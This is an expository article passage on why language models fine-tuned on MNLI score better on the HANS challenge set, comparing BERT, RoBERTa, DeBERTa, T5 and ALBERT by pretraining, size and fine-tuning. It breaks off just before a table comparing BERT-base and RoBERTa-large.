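# Why language models fine-tuned on MNLI improve on HANS: pretraining, model size and rare counterexamples

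## The inference task, the HANS test and the lexical-overlap heuristic

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how their meanings relate. It labels the pair entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes it false, and neutral if the premise does neither. Researchers use the task to test language understanding because, in principle, it requires little beyond knowing what the sentences mean.

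The inference task is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the example that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. The two premises contain the same words, so a system that only checks whether the hypothesis's words appear in the premise will answer "entailment" both times and get only the first right. This faulty rule, that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its own words, is called the lexical-overlap heuristic.

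In 2019, a leading language model trained on the standard NLI dataset gave answers that almost always fit this rule. Later models trained on the same dataset depart from it far more often. Explaining the change requires some detail about the dataset, the test that exposed the rule, and how researchers score that test.

### Where the word overlap in MNLI comes from

MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, has 392,702 training pairs. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) took premises from ten sources of written and spoken American English, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government documents and fiction, though only five of the ten supply training pairs. They showed each premise to a crowdworker and asked for three new sentences: one definitely correct given the premise, one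 that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses, so the three labels are about equally common. A total of 387 crowdworkers contributed.

Williams and colleagues had four more workers label each development and test pair, and used the majority label. The training pairs keep the label given by whoever wrote them. The majority overruled the writer on 5.6% of the checked pairs, so the training set presumably contains errors at a similar rate. These errors hardly matter for common kinds of pair, but for very rare kinds, a few wrong labels could make up a sizeable share of the examples.

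A crowdworker who has to quickly write a sentence that is definitely correct given the premise can copy the premise and trim it. One premise in MNLI reports that at 8:34 an air traffic controller "received a third transmission" from a flight. The worker wrote an entailed hypothesis by dropping the time and changing "received" to "got". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked for traces of this habit in SNLI, an older dataset whose premises are image captions and whose hypotheses were written by crowdworkers in the same way. Entailed hypotheses in SNLI are short, and 8.8% of them consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the neutral and contradiction hypotheses. Both findings fit the explanation that workers deleted words from the premise, though this is inferred from the finished sentences,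 not observed. Gururangan and colleagues report similar trends in MNLI.

The usual measure of overlap is the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, write it as

$$\text{overlap}(p,h) = \frac{|h \cap p|}{|h|}$$

where $p$ and $h$ are the words of the premise and the hypothesis. Full overlap is the case where the ratio equals 1. It is rare in MNLI. In a recount by Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, only 1.6% of the entailment pairs have it. Yet about nine in ten of the MNLI pairs with full overlap are entailments. A model that answered "entailment" to every full-overlap pair, and labelled everything else perfectly, would get fewer than one training pair in a thousand wrong. Training gives it almost no reason to give the shortcut up, and a held-out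 sample of MNLI, with the same proportions, would not reveal the problem.

### Three heuristics and thirty templates

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to make the problem visible. Every pair in it has full overlap, but half of the pairs are not entailments. The test covers three versions of the shortcut, each stricter about which hypotheses it accepts:

| Heuristic | Rule | A pair where it works | A pair where it fails |
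|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made of its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
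| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase in its parse tree | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

A parse tree is a diagram of how words group into phrases and phrases into a sentence. "The artist slept" is a complete clause inside its premise, whereas "the actor danced" is only three adjacent words, because "the actor" belongs with "near". The heuristics are nested, because every constituent is an unbroken run of words, and every unbroken run is made of the premise's words. McCoy and colleagues kept the parts of HANS separate, so no hypothesis in the lexical-overlap part appears in its premise as an unbroken run. In this literature, "lexical overlap" therefore refers both to the general rule and to one third of HANS.

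The pairs come from templates such as "The N1 P the N2 V → The N2 V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. This template yields pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran → The actor ran". Each of the three heuristics has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each of the 30 templates produces 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000.

Templates produce stilted sentences, but they allow controls that natural text does not. Nearly any noun in HANS can plausibly be the subject or object of nearly any verb, so there is no pair like "The student read the book → The book read the student", which a model could reject just because books don't read. McCoy and colleagues also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction that the template needs, because a model has to know, for example, that a whole clause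 can follow "believed" to reject "The doctor believed the lawyer" as a consequence of "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer". The drawback of templates is that they limit variety. The 15,000 non-entailment pairs are variations on fifteen sentence patterns, so a model that masters three of those patterns gains 20 points of accuracy on that half of the test.

HANS has two labels where MNLI has three, because the line between neutral and contradiction is often unclear for these sentences. Given "The judge helped the actor", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral, since each may have helped the other, or a contradiction, since mentioning only one direction suggests that the other didn't happen. A model fine-tuned on MNLI picks the most probable of its three labels, and the scorer counts both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues also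 tried adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities before picking a label, and merging the two labels before training, but neither made much difference.

### The 2019 result

BERT, the model that matters most here, is trained in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses large amounts of unlabelled text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the model at Google on 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The model learned to guess words hidden from a passage (15% of the word pieces at a time) and to judge whether one stretch of text followed another in the source. Neither exercise uses entailment labels. In the second stage, fine-tuning, the researcher adds a small output layer with one output per label and continues training on labelled examples, here the MNLI pairs. This adjusts all the model's parameters, of which BERT-base, the smaller version, has 110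 million. Devlin and colleagues used three epochs, or passes through the labelled data. Fine-tuning takes at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. BERT learns about English mostly during pretraining, but it can learn to link sentence pairs to the word "entailment" only during fine-tuning.

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and compared it with three older designs that had no such pretraining. DA matches words between the two sentences and ignores their order, ESIM reads each sentence in sequence, and SPINN combines words along a parse tree. All four were at least 93% accurate on every part of HANS where the right answer is entailment. On the other half, where chance is 50%, they scored as follows:

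| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap, non-entailment | Subsequence, non-entailment | Constituent, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT-base | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT-base did better than the others on two of the three parts but still got the large majority of these pairs wrong. The exact accuracies depend a good deal on chance in fine-tuning. When McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times, the average accuracies on the three parts were 28%, 5% and 13%. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, repeated the test with three runs and somewhat different fine-tuning settings, and got lower accuracies of 10%, 1% and 5%. MNLI accuracy was between 84% and 85% in both studies. The broad finding has held for seven years, but the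 16% figure for lexical overlap is only a rough estimate.

To check whether HANS is simply too hard, McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of it to people. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, and three linguists unfamiliar with the project averaged 97%. The crowdworkers' average excludes 105 of the 200 participants, who had failed at least one very easy control question, and is still lower than the 92% that an earlier study found for the same population on MNLI. Some of the sentences mislead human readers. In one psycholinguistic experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin.

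The kinds of errors that the crowdworkers and BERT made are more telling. The crowdworkers scored 75% on entailment pairs and 77% on non-entailment pairs, a pattern that careless reading would explain. BERT scored 97% on entailment pairs but only 12% on non-entailment pairs, and careless reading would not explain that gap.

### From overall accuracy to non-entailment accuracy

Many papers report a single HANS figure, the accuracy over all 30,000 pairs. Because the halves are equal in size, overall accuracy $A$ is the mean of entailment accuracy $E$ and non-entailment accuracy $N$, and so

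$$N = 2A - E$$

A model that follows the heuristic perfectly has $E = 100\%$ and $N = 0\%$, which gives an overall score of 50% that a reader unfamiliar with the test could mistake for guessing. If a model gets all the entailment pairs right, each point of overall accuracy above 50% corresponds to two points on the non-entailment pairs. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, measured 77% overall for RoBERTa-large, a bigger successor of BERT with far more pretraining text. If its entailment answers were all correct, it got 54% of the non-entailment pairs right, which is much more than BERT-base did in 2019 but still far from all of them.

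The conversion works only while entailment accuracy stays near 100%, and some training methods lower it. Rajaee and colleagues report accuracy on both halves of HANS for several versions of BERT-base. With ordinary fine-tuning, their model scored 63.9% overall. The conversion gives 28% for non-entailment, and the measured value was 29%. They also trained a version with product of experts, a debiasing method in which a weak model first learns the superficial cues and the main model then learns less from pairs that those cues are enough to classify. That version scored 66.9% overall, which converts to 34% for non-entailment, but the measured value was 62% because entailment accuracy had dropped to 72%.

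Since $E$ cannot exceed 100%, the converted number is always a minimum, and RoBERTa-large's 54% may be a slight underestimate. A high non-entailment figure is not much use alone either, because a model that answered "neutral" to everything would score 100% on that half of HANS and 0% on the other. The comparison should therefore include both figures where a study gives them.

### Two possible sources of the improvement

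BERT could probably represent the relevant grammar when it failed HANS in 2019. Other tests had shown that the same pretrained model handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires at least telling subjects from objects. Yet after fine-tuning on MNLI, it scored 0% on pairs that swap the two, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer → The lawyer saw the doctor". When McCoy and colleagues added similar pairs to the training set, it got essentially all of HANS right. They concluded that MNLI gives too weak a signal about how grammar bears on inference, but they could not rule out that BERT's small lead over the older models came from the amount of text in its pretraining.

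RoBERTa-large was fine-tuned on the same MNLI data as BERT-base, with the same shortage of pairs that contradict the heuristic, so its higher HANS score must come from something about the model. Richer pretraining might let a model reject a bad inference even if MNLI contained no such pairs. Or it might only help the model learn faster from the few that MNLI does contain, in which case removing them should eliminate the gain.

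## Accuracy across BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5, and how their pretraining differs

In the clearest comparison of model families, from 2020, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on MNLI for 20 epochs, using five random seeds per model. For each run, they kept the version with the best accuracy on the MNLI development set. The models were BERT-base, BERT-large (340 million parameters), RoBERTa-base, RoBERTa-large, and a BERT-base that started from random weights with no pretraining. The RoBERTa models share BERT's architecture but were pretrained on ten times as much text.

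Two studies add newer models. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v3-large, a later model from Microsoft, for up to five epochs. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters for three epochs. These include DeBERTa-v3 and T5, a family of Google models that produce their answers as text.

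| Model | Study | Epochs | Runs | MNLI | HANS overall | HANS non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | Tu and colleagues, 2020 | up to 20 | 5 | 67.9% | 49.9% | probably near 0% |
| BERT-base | Tu and colleagues, 2020 | up to 20 | 5 | 84.5% | 62.5% | at least 25% |
| BERT-large | Tu and colleagues, 2020 | up to 20 | 5 | 86.2% | 71.4% | at least 43% |
| RoBERTa-base | Tu and colleagues, 2020 | up to 20 | 5 | 87.4% | 74.1% | at least 48% |
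| RoBERTa-large | Tu and colleagues, 2020 | up to 20 | 5 | 89.1% | 77.1% | at least 54% |
| RoBERTa-large | Reif and Schwartz, 2023 | up to 5 | 3 | 90.4% | 78.2% | 56.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | Gupta and colleagues, 2023 | 3 | 3 | 89.7% | at most 80% | not reported |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | Reif and Schwartz, 2023 | up to 5 | 3 | 91.1% | not reported | not reported |
| T5-11B | Gupta and colleagues, 2023 | 3 | fewer than 3 | 91.5% | at most 82% | not reported |

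Of the non-entailment figures here, only the one from Reif and Schwartz was measured directly. The "at least" entries are converted from overall accuracy, and the two "at most" entries are calculated in the subsection on DeBERTa and T5.

Other groups have closely reproduced the RoBERTa results. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports 75.7% overall for RoBERTa-large. *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) reports 77.6% for a RoBERTa model, with 99.7% on entailment pairs and 55.5% on non-entailment pairs, almost exactly what Reif and Schwartz found. *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models* (2023) reports 73.5% for RoBERTa-base, within a point of Tu and colleagues' figure.

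Reported HANS accuracy varies much more for BERT-base. McCoy and colleagues' 2019 result comes to about 54% overall, while *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) reports 62.4%. RoBERTa-large therefore improves on BERT-base by about 23 points using the first figure, or about 15 using the second. Differences in the number of training epochs and in random seeds explain part of the gap between the two results.

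### The gap between BERT and RoBERTa on one part of HANS

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, measured both kinds of pair separately, though only on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. They ran each model six times and took the median. After six epochs, the results were:

| Model | MNLI | Entailment | Non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
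| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT-large | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

Non-entailment accuracy alone understates the difference between the families. BERT-base labels 43.5% of non-entailment pairs correctly but mislabels 38% of entailment pairs, so the mean of its two accuracies is 53%, hardly better than guessing. It predicts "entailment" less often than a model that follows the heuristic, but it barely distinguishes the two kinds of pair. RoBERTa-base separates them much better, with a mean accuracy of 87%.

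The RoBERTa-base average agrees with the 88.5% that Tu and colleagues found on this part of HANS. But their BERT-base scored 75.8%, over 20 points higher than Bandel and colleagues' model, which is another sign that a single BERT-base figure is an unreliable baseline.

In both studies, RoBERTa-base does better than BERT-large with about a third of the parameters. Tu and colleagues found a difference of 2.7 points on the whole test, with standard deviations across seeds below 1 point, so luck in fine-tuning is unlikely to explain it. But the order reverses when fine-tuning is short. After one epoch, Bandel and colleagues' BERT-large got 27.6% of the non-entailment pairs right and RoBERTa-base only 9.7%. Rajaee and colleagues found only a small gap on non-entailment pairs with full overlap, where BERT scored 13% and RoBERTa 18%. Some of the benefit of RoBERTa's pretraining therefore appears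 only after enough fine-tuning on MNLI.

### BERT with and without pretraining

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of BERT-base with the same architecture on the same MNLI data, using the same procedure. The version without pretraining scored 49.9% on HANS, and the pretrained version scored 62.5%.

The unpretrained BERT's 49.9% probably does not come from guessing. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) reports that models trained on MNLI in the ordinary way almost always answer "entailment" on HANS. If the unpretrained BERT did the same, its accuracy on non-entailment pairs was close to zero, and pretraining raised it to at least 25%.

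Pretraining also raised MNLI accuracy, from 67.9% to 84.5%. The unpretrained model gets nearly a third of MNLI pairs wrong, so it may fail HANS because it is bad at inference in general. Pretraining may then raise the HANS score by making the model better at the whole task. The rest of the table doesn't rule this out, because the pretrained models rank in the same order on both tests.

Older models provide some evidence against this view. Tu and colleagues quote 78.1% on MNLI and 49.1% on HANS for ESIM, one of the models McCoy and colleagues tested. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* reports 78.7% and 50.6% for a co-attention model, which compares the words of the two sentences with each other. Both score more than 10 points higher on MNLI than the unpretrained BERT, which gets about 68%, but neither is meaningfully better on HANS.

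Pretraining is not enough either. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) includes TinyBERT, a much smaller pretrained relative of BERT. TinyBERT scored 68.2% on MNLI development pairs from genres outside the training set, about what the unpretrained BERT-base scored on pairs from its training genres. On HANS, TinyBERT correctly classified 0% of the subsequence non-entailment pairs and 1.3% of the constituent ones, so it followed the heuristic as closely as the unpretrained BERT-base did.

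Results from OPT-125M, a small pretrained model from Meta, are weak evidence to the contrary. Gupta and colleagues found that it scored only 74.4% on MNLI, below ESIM, but 56.1% on the subsequence part of HANS, where ESIM scored at most 51%. However, they singled out this result because it was the most favourable of 19, so chance may have inflated it.

A pretrained model can reach high MNLI accuracy and still fail on HANS. After one epoch, Bandel and colleagues' BERT-base scored 83.8% on MNLI but got only 3.6% of the lexical-overlap non-entailment pairs right, which means it followed the overlap heuristic almost every time.

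These results suggest that pretraining is needed for the gain but doesn't produce it alone. Fully separating the effect of pretraining from general skill at the task would require an unpretrained model that reaches about 84% on MNLI, or several pretrained models limited to 78%. The best unpretrained model in these studies reaches only 79%.

### DeBERTa and T5

Gupta and colleagues tested far more models than the other studies covered here, but for each combination of training set and test, they report only the model with the best result relative to its accuracy on the original task. For MNLI and the lexical-overlap part of HANS, that model is DeBERTa-v3-base, which scored 89.7% on MNLI and 98.5% on this part of HANS. It therefore classified at least 97% of the non-entailment pairs in this part correctly.

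That result is nearly perfect on the lexical overlap pairs, which make up one third of HANS, but RoBERTa was already close. The RoBERTa model in *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models* scored 95.6% on these pairs, but only 68.1% on subsequence pairs and 69.2% on constituent pairs, for an overall score of 77.6%.

Gupta and colleagues don't report DeBERTa-v3-base's scores on the other two parts of HANS, but they do report the smallest drop from MNLI accuracy among their 19 models on each part, which limits how high its scores could be. On the subsequence part, the smallest drop was OPT-125M's 18.3 points, so DeBERTa-v3-base scored at most 71.4%. On the constituent part, the smallest drop was 18.9 points, so it scored at most 70.8%. Averaged with its 98.5% on the lexical overlap part, these limits put its accuracy on HANS as a whole at 80.2% at most.

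The same calculation works for T5-11B, the largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters. It reached 91.5% on MNLI, so its ceilings on the other two parts are 73.2% and 72.6%. Even with a perfect score on the lexical-overlap part, its overall accuracy would be at most 81.9%. RoBERTa-large, with 355 million parameters, scored 76% to 78% in the studies above. Neither DeBERTa-v3-base nor T5-11B can have scored far above that after three epochs of MNLI, although longer fine-tuning might have raised their scores.

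The paper also lists 98.9% as the best accuracy on all of HANS, which must be a mistake. That is the same as the figure for the lexical-overlap part, and the best accuracies listed for the other two parts are 71.2% and 70.3%, so the average cannot be above about 80%.

Gupta and colleagues publish HANS scores only for T5 models fine-tuned on datasets other than MNLI. T5-11B fine-tuned on SNLI, an older dataset based on image captions, scored 98.95% on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. Fine-tuned on WANLI, it scored 92.0% on HANS overall and 97.8% on the subsequence part. WANLI has about 103,000 pairs, which a language model wrote to imitate difficult patterns in MNLI and crowdworkers then revised and labelled.

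Entering these scores in the table as MNLI results would be wrong, because the choice of fine-tuning data can matter as much as the model. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) reports that BERT correctly classified 7% of the lexical-overlap non-entailment pairs after fine-tuning on MNLI and 45% after fine-tuning on SNLI. InferSent, an older model without BERT's pretraining, barely improved, from 1% with MNLI to 2% with SNLI.

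T5-11B shows a similar effect. It scored 92.0% on HANS when fine-tuned on WANLI and at most 81.9% when fine-tuned on MNLI, a difference of more than 10 points with no change to pretraining. WANLI differs from MNLI in many ways, so this comparison doesn't identify which kind of example caused the improvement.

### What changes from one family to the next

The names of the families stand for whole pretraining recipes, and each recipe changes several things together.

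| Model | Pretraining text | Exercise during pretraining | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 16GB | Guess hidden words; judge whether one passage follows another | |
| RoBERTa | 160GB | Guess hidden words | Longer training, larger batches, new vocabulary |
| DeBERTa v1 | 78GB | Guess hidden words | New attention mechanism |
| DeBERTa v3 | 160GB | Spot words that another model has replaced | Attention as in v1, larger vocabulary |
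| T5 | About 750GB | Fill in missing stretches of text | Supervised tasks, including MNLI; separate parts for reading and writing |

Tu and colleagues accurately describe RoBERTa as having the same architecture as BERT and ten times the pretraining text, but RoBERTa also trained for longer, on far more passages at each step, and without BERT's task of judging whether two passages belong together. Its corpus also adds news and other web pages. The BERT that Tu and colleagues used was pretrained only on lower-case text, whereas their RoBERTa was pretrained on text with ordinary capitalisation.

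"More text" can also mean either more distinct text or more text processed, counting repeats. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT for about 40 passes over its corpus. RoBERTa's pretraining increased both quantities, so comparing it with BERT can't show whether the new text helped or whether more training on the old text would have done as well.

If entailment accuracy was close to 100% throughout, Tu and colleagues' results imply that RoBERTa beat BERT on the non-entailment half of HANS by about 23 points at base size and 11 points at large size. These gains come from RoBERTa's pretraining recipe as a whole, and it is unknown how much of them is due to the extra text.

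DeBERTa gives a reason to doubt that pretraining text explains most of the difference in accuracy. Attention determines how much each word's representation draws on every other word's. BERT and RoBERTa add position information to each word's vector, so attention works on a blend of the two. DeBERTa uses separate vectors for the word and its distance from the other words, and computes attention from both. This could plausibly help on HANS, where many pairs contain the same words in a different order, but none of these studies tested the mechanism separately.

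DeBERTa-v3-base was pretrained on the same amount of text as RoBERTa-base. It scored 98.5% on the lexical-overlap part of HANS after three epochs of fine-tuning, whereas Tu and colleagues' RoBERTa-base scored 88.5% after up to 20. A larger corpus cannot explain this 10-point gain, which is nearly as large as the 12.7-point gap between BERT-base and RoBERTa-base in Tu and colleagues' study. The cause could be DeBERTa's attention mechanism, its different pretraining task or its additional parameters (184 million against 124 million, largely because of its bigger vocabulary). If changes like these can add 10 points, RoBERTa's changes other than the extra text could also account for much of its lead over BERT.

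None of the studies in the table tested DeBERTa v1, which was pretrained on about half as much text as RoBERTa. If it outperformed RoBERTa, that would show that a model can do better on HANS with less pretraining text.

The original T5 checkpoints, the saved models that researchers start from, were trained on a mixture of supervised tasks that included MNLI. Their training therefore included MNLI's labelled pairs, even the few that contradict the heuristic, before anyone fine-tuned them. A high HANS score from T5 would be weak evidence about the effect of pretraining on unlabelled text. Flan-T5, a version trained further on many tasks phrased as instructions, has the same problem to a greater degree. Gupta and colleagues used Flan-T5 for a different set of tests and did not report its HANS accuracy.

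### Which comparisons can isolate the amount of text

None of the comparisons between model families isolates the effect of more pretraining text. Comparing the two BERT-base models isolates the effect of pretraining as a whole, but their MNLI accuracy also differs greatly. BERT and RoBERTa models of the same size differ in several ways, including the text they were pretrained on. DeBERTa-v3 and RoBERTa were pretrained on roughly the same amount of text, so comparing them can show that other changes matter, but not what more text would do. T5's pretraining mixes unlabelled text with labelled examples of the task under study.

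Work from 2025 doesn't fill the gap. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) still fine-tunes BERT-base for three epochs, to match earlier studies. Zhang and Pavlick instead used Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter Meta model pretrained to predict the next word. It differs from BERT in size, architecture, pretraining task and training text, so a difference in accuracy between the two would have even more possible explanations than one between BERT and RoBERTa.

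A proper test would be to pretrain one architecture several times, changing only the amount of text and not the number of training steps, then fine-tune every copy on MNLI in the same way. This is feasible at BERT's scale. *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023) pretrained BERT-type models on the British National Corpus, which has about 3% as many words as BERT's original corpus, and included HANS among the tests.

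The test would also need more than one pretraining run for each amount of text. Studies usually repeat the fine-tuning with new seeds but start from the same released checkpoint, so they cover only one pretraining run each of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) found that RoBERTa-base generalised more consistently than BERT-large, but for this reason could not establish whether the cause was RoBERTa's pretraining recipe or a lucky checkpoint.

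## Model size when the pretraining text is the same

BERT comes in many sizes pretrained on the same kind of text, so comparing them shows the effect of size without the extra text that RoBERTa had. Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019) built 24 versions with 4 million to 110 million parameters in *Well-Read Students Learn Better*. They used Devlin and colleagues' pretraining procedure and text sources. The versions differ in their number of layers (the processing steps that a text passes through in turn) and their width (the number of values that represent each word piece inside a layer).

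In 2021, *Generalization in NLI* reported MNLI and HANS results for four of these small models and for the original BERT-base and BERT-large. The team fine-tuned every model with two training programs, the standard one from a popular software library and its own, which ran for four epochs. The HANS figures are overall accuracies.

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | MNLI, standard program | HANS, standard program | MNLI, own program | HANS, own program |
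|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 128 | 4.4M | 64.5% | 50.0% | 67.4% | 50.0% |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 256 | 11.3M | 72.3% | 51.0% | 76.3% | 52.3% |
| BERT-small | 4 | 512 | 29.1M | 76.5% | 50.4% | 78.4% | 51.1% |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 512 | 41.7M | 79.6% | 51.0% | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 110M | 83.7% | 54.0% | 84.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 340M | 85.9% | 72.0% | 86.5% | 77.8% |

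With the standard program, MNLI accuracy rises by 15 points from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, while HANS accuracy stays within about a point of 50%. From BERT-base to BERT-large, MNLI accuracy rises by only 2 points, but HANS accuracy rises by 18. If both of these larger models got every entailment pair right, BERT-base classified 8% of the non-entailment pairs correctly and BERT-large 44%.

### What happens while the HANS score is flat

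An overall score near 50% doesn't show whether the small models follow the heuristic or guess. Bandel and colleagues published the accuracy on each kind of pair for three of them, on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. Their six runs per model used six random seeds and two learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters). The medians after six epochs, with the two larger BERTs for comparison, were:

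| Model | Entailment | Non-entailment | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 97.6% | 2.7% | 50.2% |
| BERT-mini | 63.7% | 35.3% | 49.5% |
| BERT-medium | 70.8% | 33.7% | 52.3% |
| BERT-base | 62.0% | 43.5% | 52.8% |
| BERT-large | 82.6% | 68.0% | 75.3% |

BERT-tiny follows the overlap heuristic almost perfectly. BERT-mini does not: it rejects 35% of the non-entailment pairs, but it also rejects 36% of the entailment pairs, so its rejections have nothing to do with the right answer. BERT-medium and BERT-base are only slightly more selective. The flat stretch therefore covers a real change in behaviour, from accepting nearly everything to rejecting pairs more or less at random. Among the BERT models, only BERT-large rejects the right pairs much more often than the wrong ones. (The two medians for a model may come from different runs, so the means are approximate.)

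Bandel and colleagues summarise their results by subtracting non-entailment accuracy from entailment accuracy, and they treat a small difference as a sign that the model relies little on overlap. This measure ignores overall accuracy, so random guessing would get a nearly perfect score of about zero. By the same measure, BERT-base (18.5) looks slightly better than RoBERTa-base (21.2), although RoBERTa-base is more than 30 points more accurate on both entailment and non-entailment examples.

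MNLI accuracy can rise this far without any effect on HANS, probably because most of MNLI doesn't require the ability that HANS tests. Pairs that contradict the heuristic are so rare in MNLI that a small model can ignore them and still improve by learning about word meanings, negation and typical contradictions. BERT-medium's 80% on MNLI is about what the best models without pretraining reached, and those models also scored about 50% on HANS. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but it fits both sets of results.

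*Generalization in NLI* describes a threshold, with larger models doing better on HANS only past a certain size. But that size depends on the fine-tuning, so there is no fixed number of parameters at which BERT starts to pass HANS. With the team's own program, the big jump comes between BERT-medium (52%) and BERT-base (69%), one size earlier than with the standard program. The same pretrained BERT-base scores 15 points higher with the team's program than with the standard one, nearly as much as the standard program's gap between BERT-base and BERT-large. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava got 52.4% for BERT-base, about what BERT-medium scored with the team's program.

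### ALBERT's small parameter count

ALBERT, another Google model, is a problem for any explanation based on the number of parameters. In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's general design but made two changes to shrink it. BERT stores a vector as wide as its layers for each of about 30,000 vocabulary entries, while ALBERT stores vectors of 128 values and widens them with one shared matrix. ALBERT also uses the same set of weights in every layer, whereas BERT has separate weights for each.

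The savings are easy to estimate. A layer of width $H$ has about $12H^2$ weights. With a vocabulary of $V$ entries, $L$ layers and short vectors of length $E$, the totals are roughly

$$\text{BERT} \approx VH + 12LH^2 \qquad\qquad \text{ALBERT} \approx VE + EH + 12H^2$$

For the base size, $V = 30{,}000$, $H = 768$, $L = 12$ and $E = 128$. This gives BERT 23 million parameters for the vocabulary and 85 million for the layers, or 108 million in total. ALBERT has 4 million for the vocabulary and 7 million for the layers, or 11 million in total. Each sentence still passes through 12 layers of width 768, so ALBERT does about as much computation as BERT-base.

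*Generalization in NLI* includes two ALBERT models, which compare with BERT as follows:

| Model | Parameters | MNLI, standard program | HANS, standard program | HANS, own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-mini | 11.3M | 72.3% | 51.0% | 52.3% |
| ALBERT-base-v2 | 11M | 83.1% | 66.6% | 69.2% |
| BERT-base | 110M | 83.7% | 54.0% | 69.0% |
| ALBERT-large-v2 | 17M | 85.1% | 70.6% | 70.5% |
| BERT-large | 340M | 85.9% | 72.0% | 77.8% |

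ALBERT-base has as many parameters as BERT-mini but scores over 15 points higher on HANS with either program. Eleven million parameters are therefore enough to score well above 50%, and the small BERTs must fail for some reason other than parameter count.

Depth might explain the difference in HANS scores between the small BERTs, which have two to eight layers, and ALBERT, which has 12 or 24. Turc and colleagues found that pretrained models benefit more from extra layers than from extra width. On a sentiment test, a model with six layers and 35 million parameters beat a wider one with two layers and 39 million. But they did not test on HANS, and depth cannot explain why ALBERT-base outscores BERT-base by almost 13 points with the standard program, since both have 12 layers of the same width.

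ALBERT's pretraining may explain that difference. ALBERT learns to predict hidden words, sometimes up to three in a row, and to judge whether two consecutive passages are in the right order. Both models in the comparison are also second versions. According to the larger model's description, Hugging Face's *ALBERT Large v2*, the second version was trained for longer and on more data than the first. Synced (2020) reports that the second version of ALBERT-base was trained for 10 million steps and the other sizes for 3 million, whereas Lan and colleagues' default was 125,000. These changes raised ALBERT-base's MNLI accuracy from 81.6% to 84.6% without changing its size.

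The ALBERT results show that a model doesn't need around 100 million parameters to do better on HANS, but they don't show which other property matters. The first versions of ALBERT would allow a fairer comparison with BERT, because Lan and colleagues pretrained their baseline models on the same books and Wikipedia text, but *Generalization in NLI* reports no HANS results for those versions. We also can't learn much about the effect of size within the family from the two ALBERT models. ALBERT-large leads ALBERT-base by 4 points with one program and 1 point with the other, while the standard deviations between runs are as high as 3 points. ALBERT-base also had over three times as many pretraining steps, which may have narrowed the gap.

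### How much of RoBERTa-large's lead comes from size

BERT-base and RoBERTa-large differ in both size and pretraining recipe. Bandel and colleagues' six-epoch results include the two models in between, which makes it possible to divide the gap. These are the non-entailment accuracies on the lexical-overlap part of HANS:

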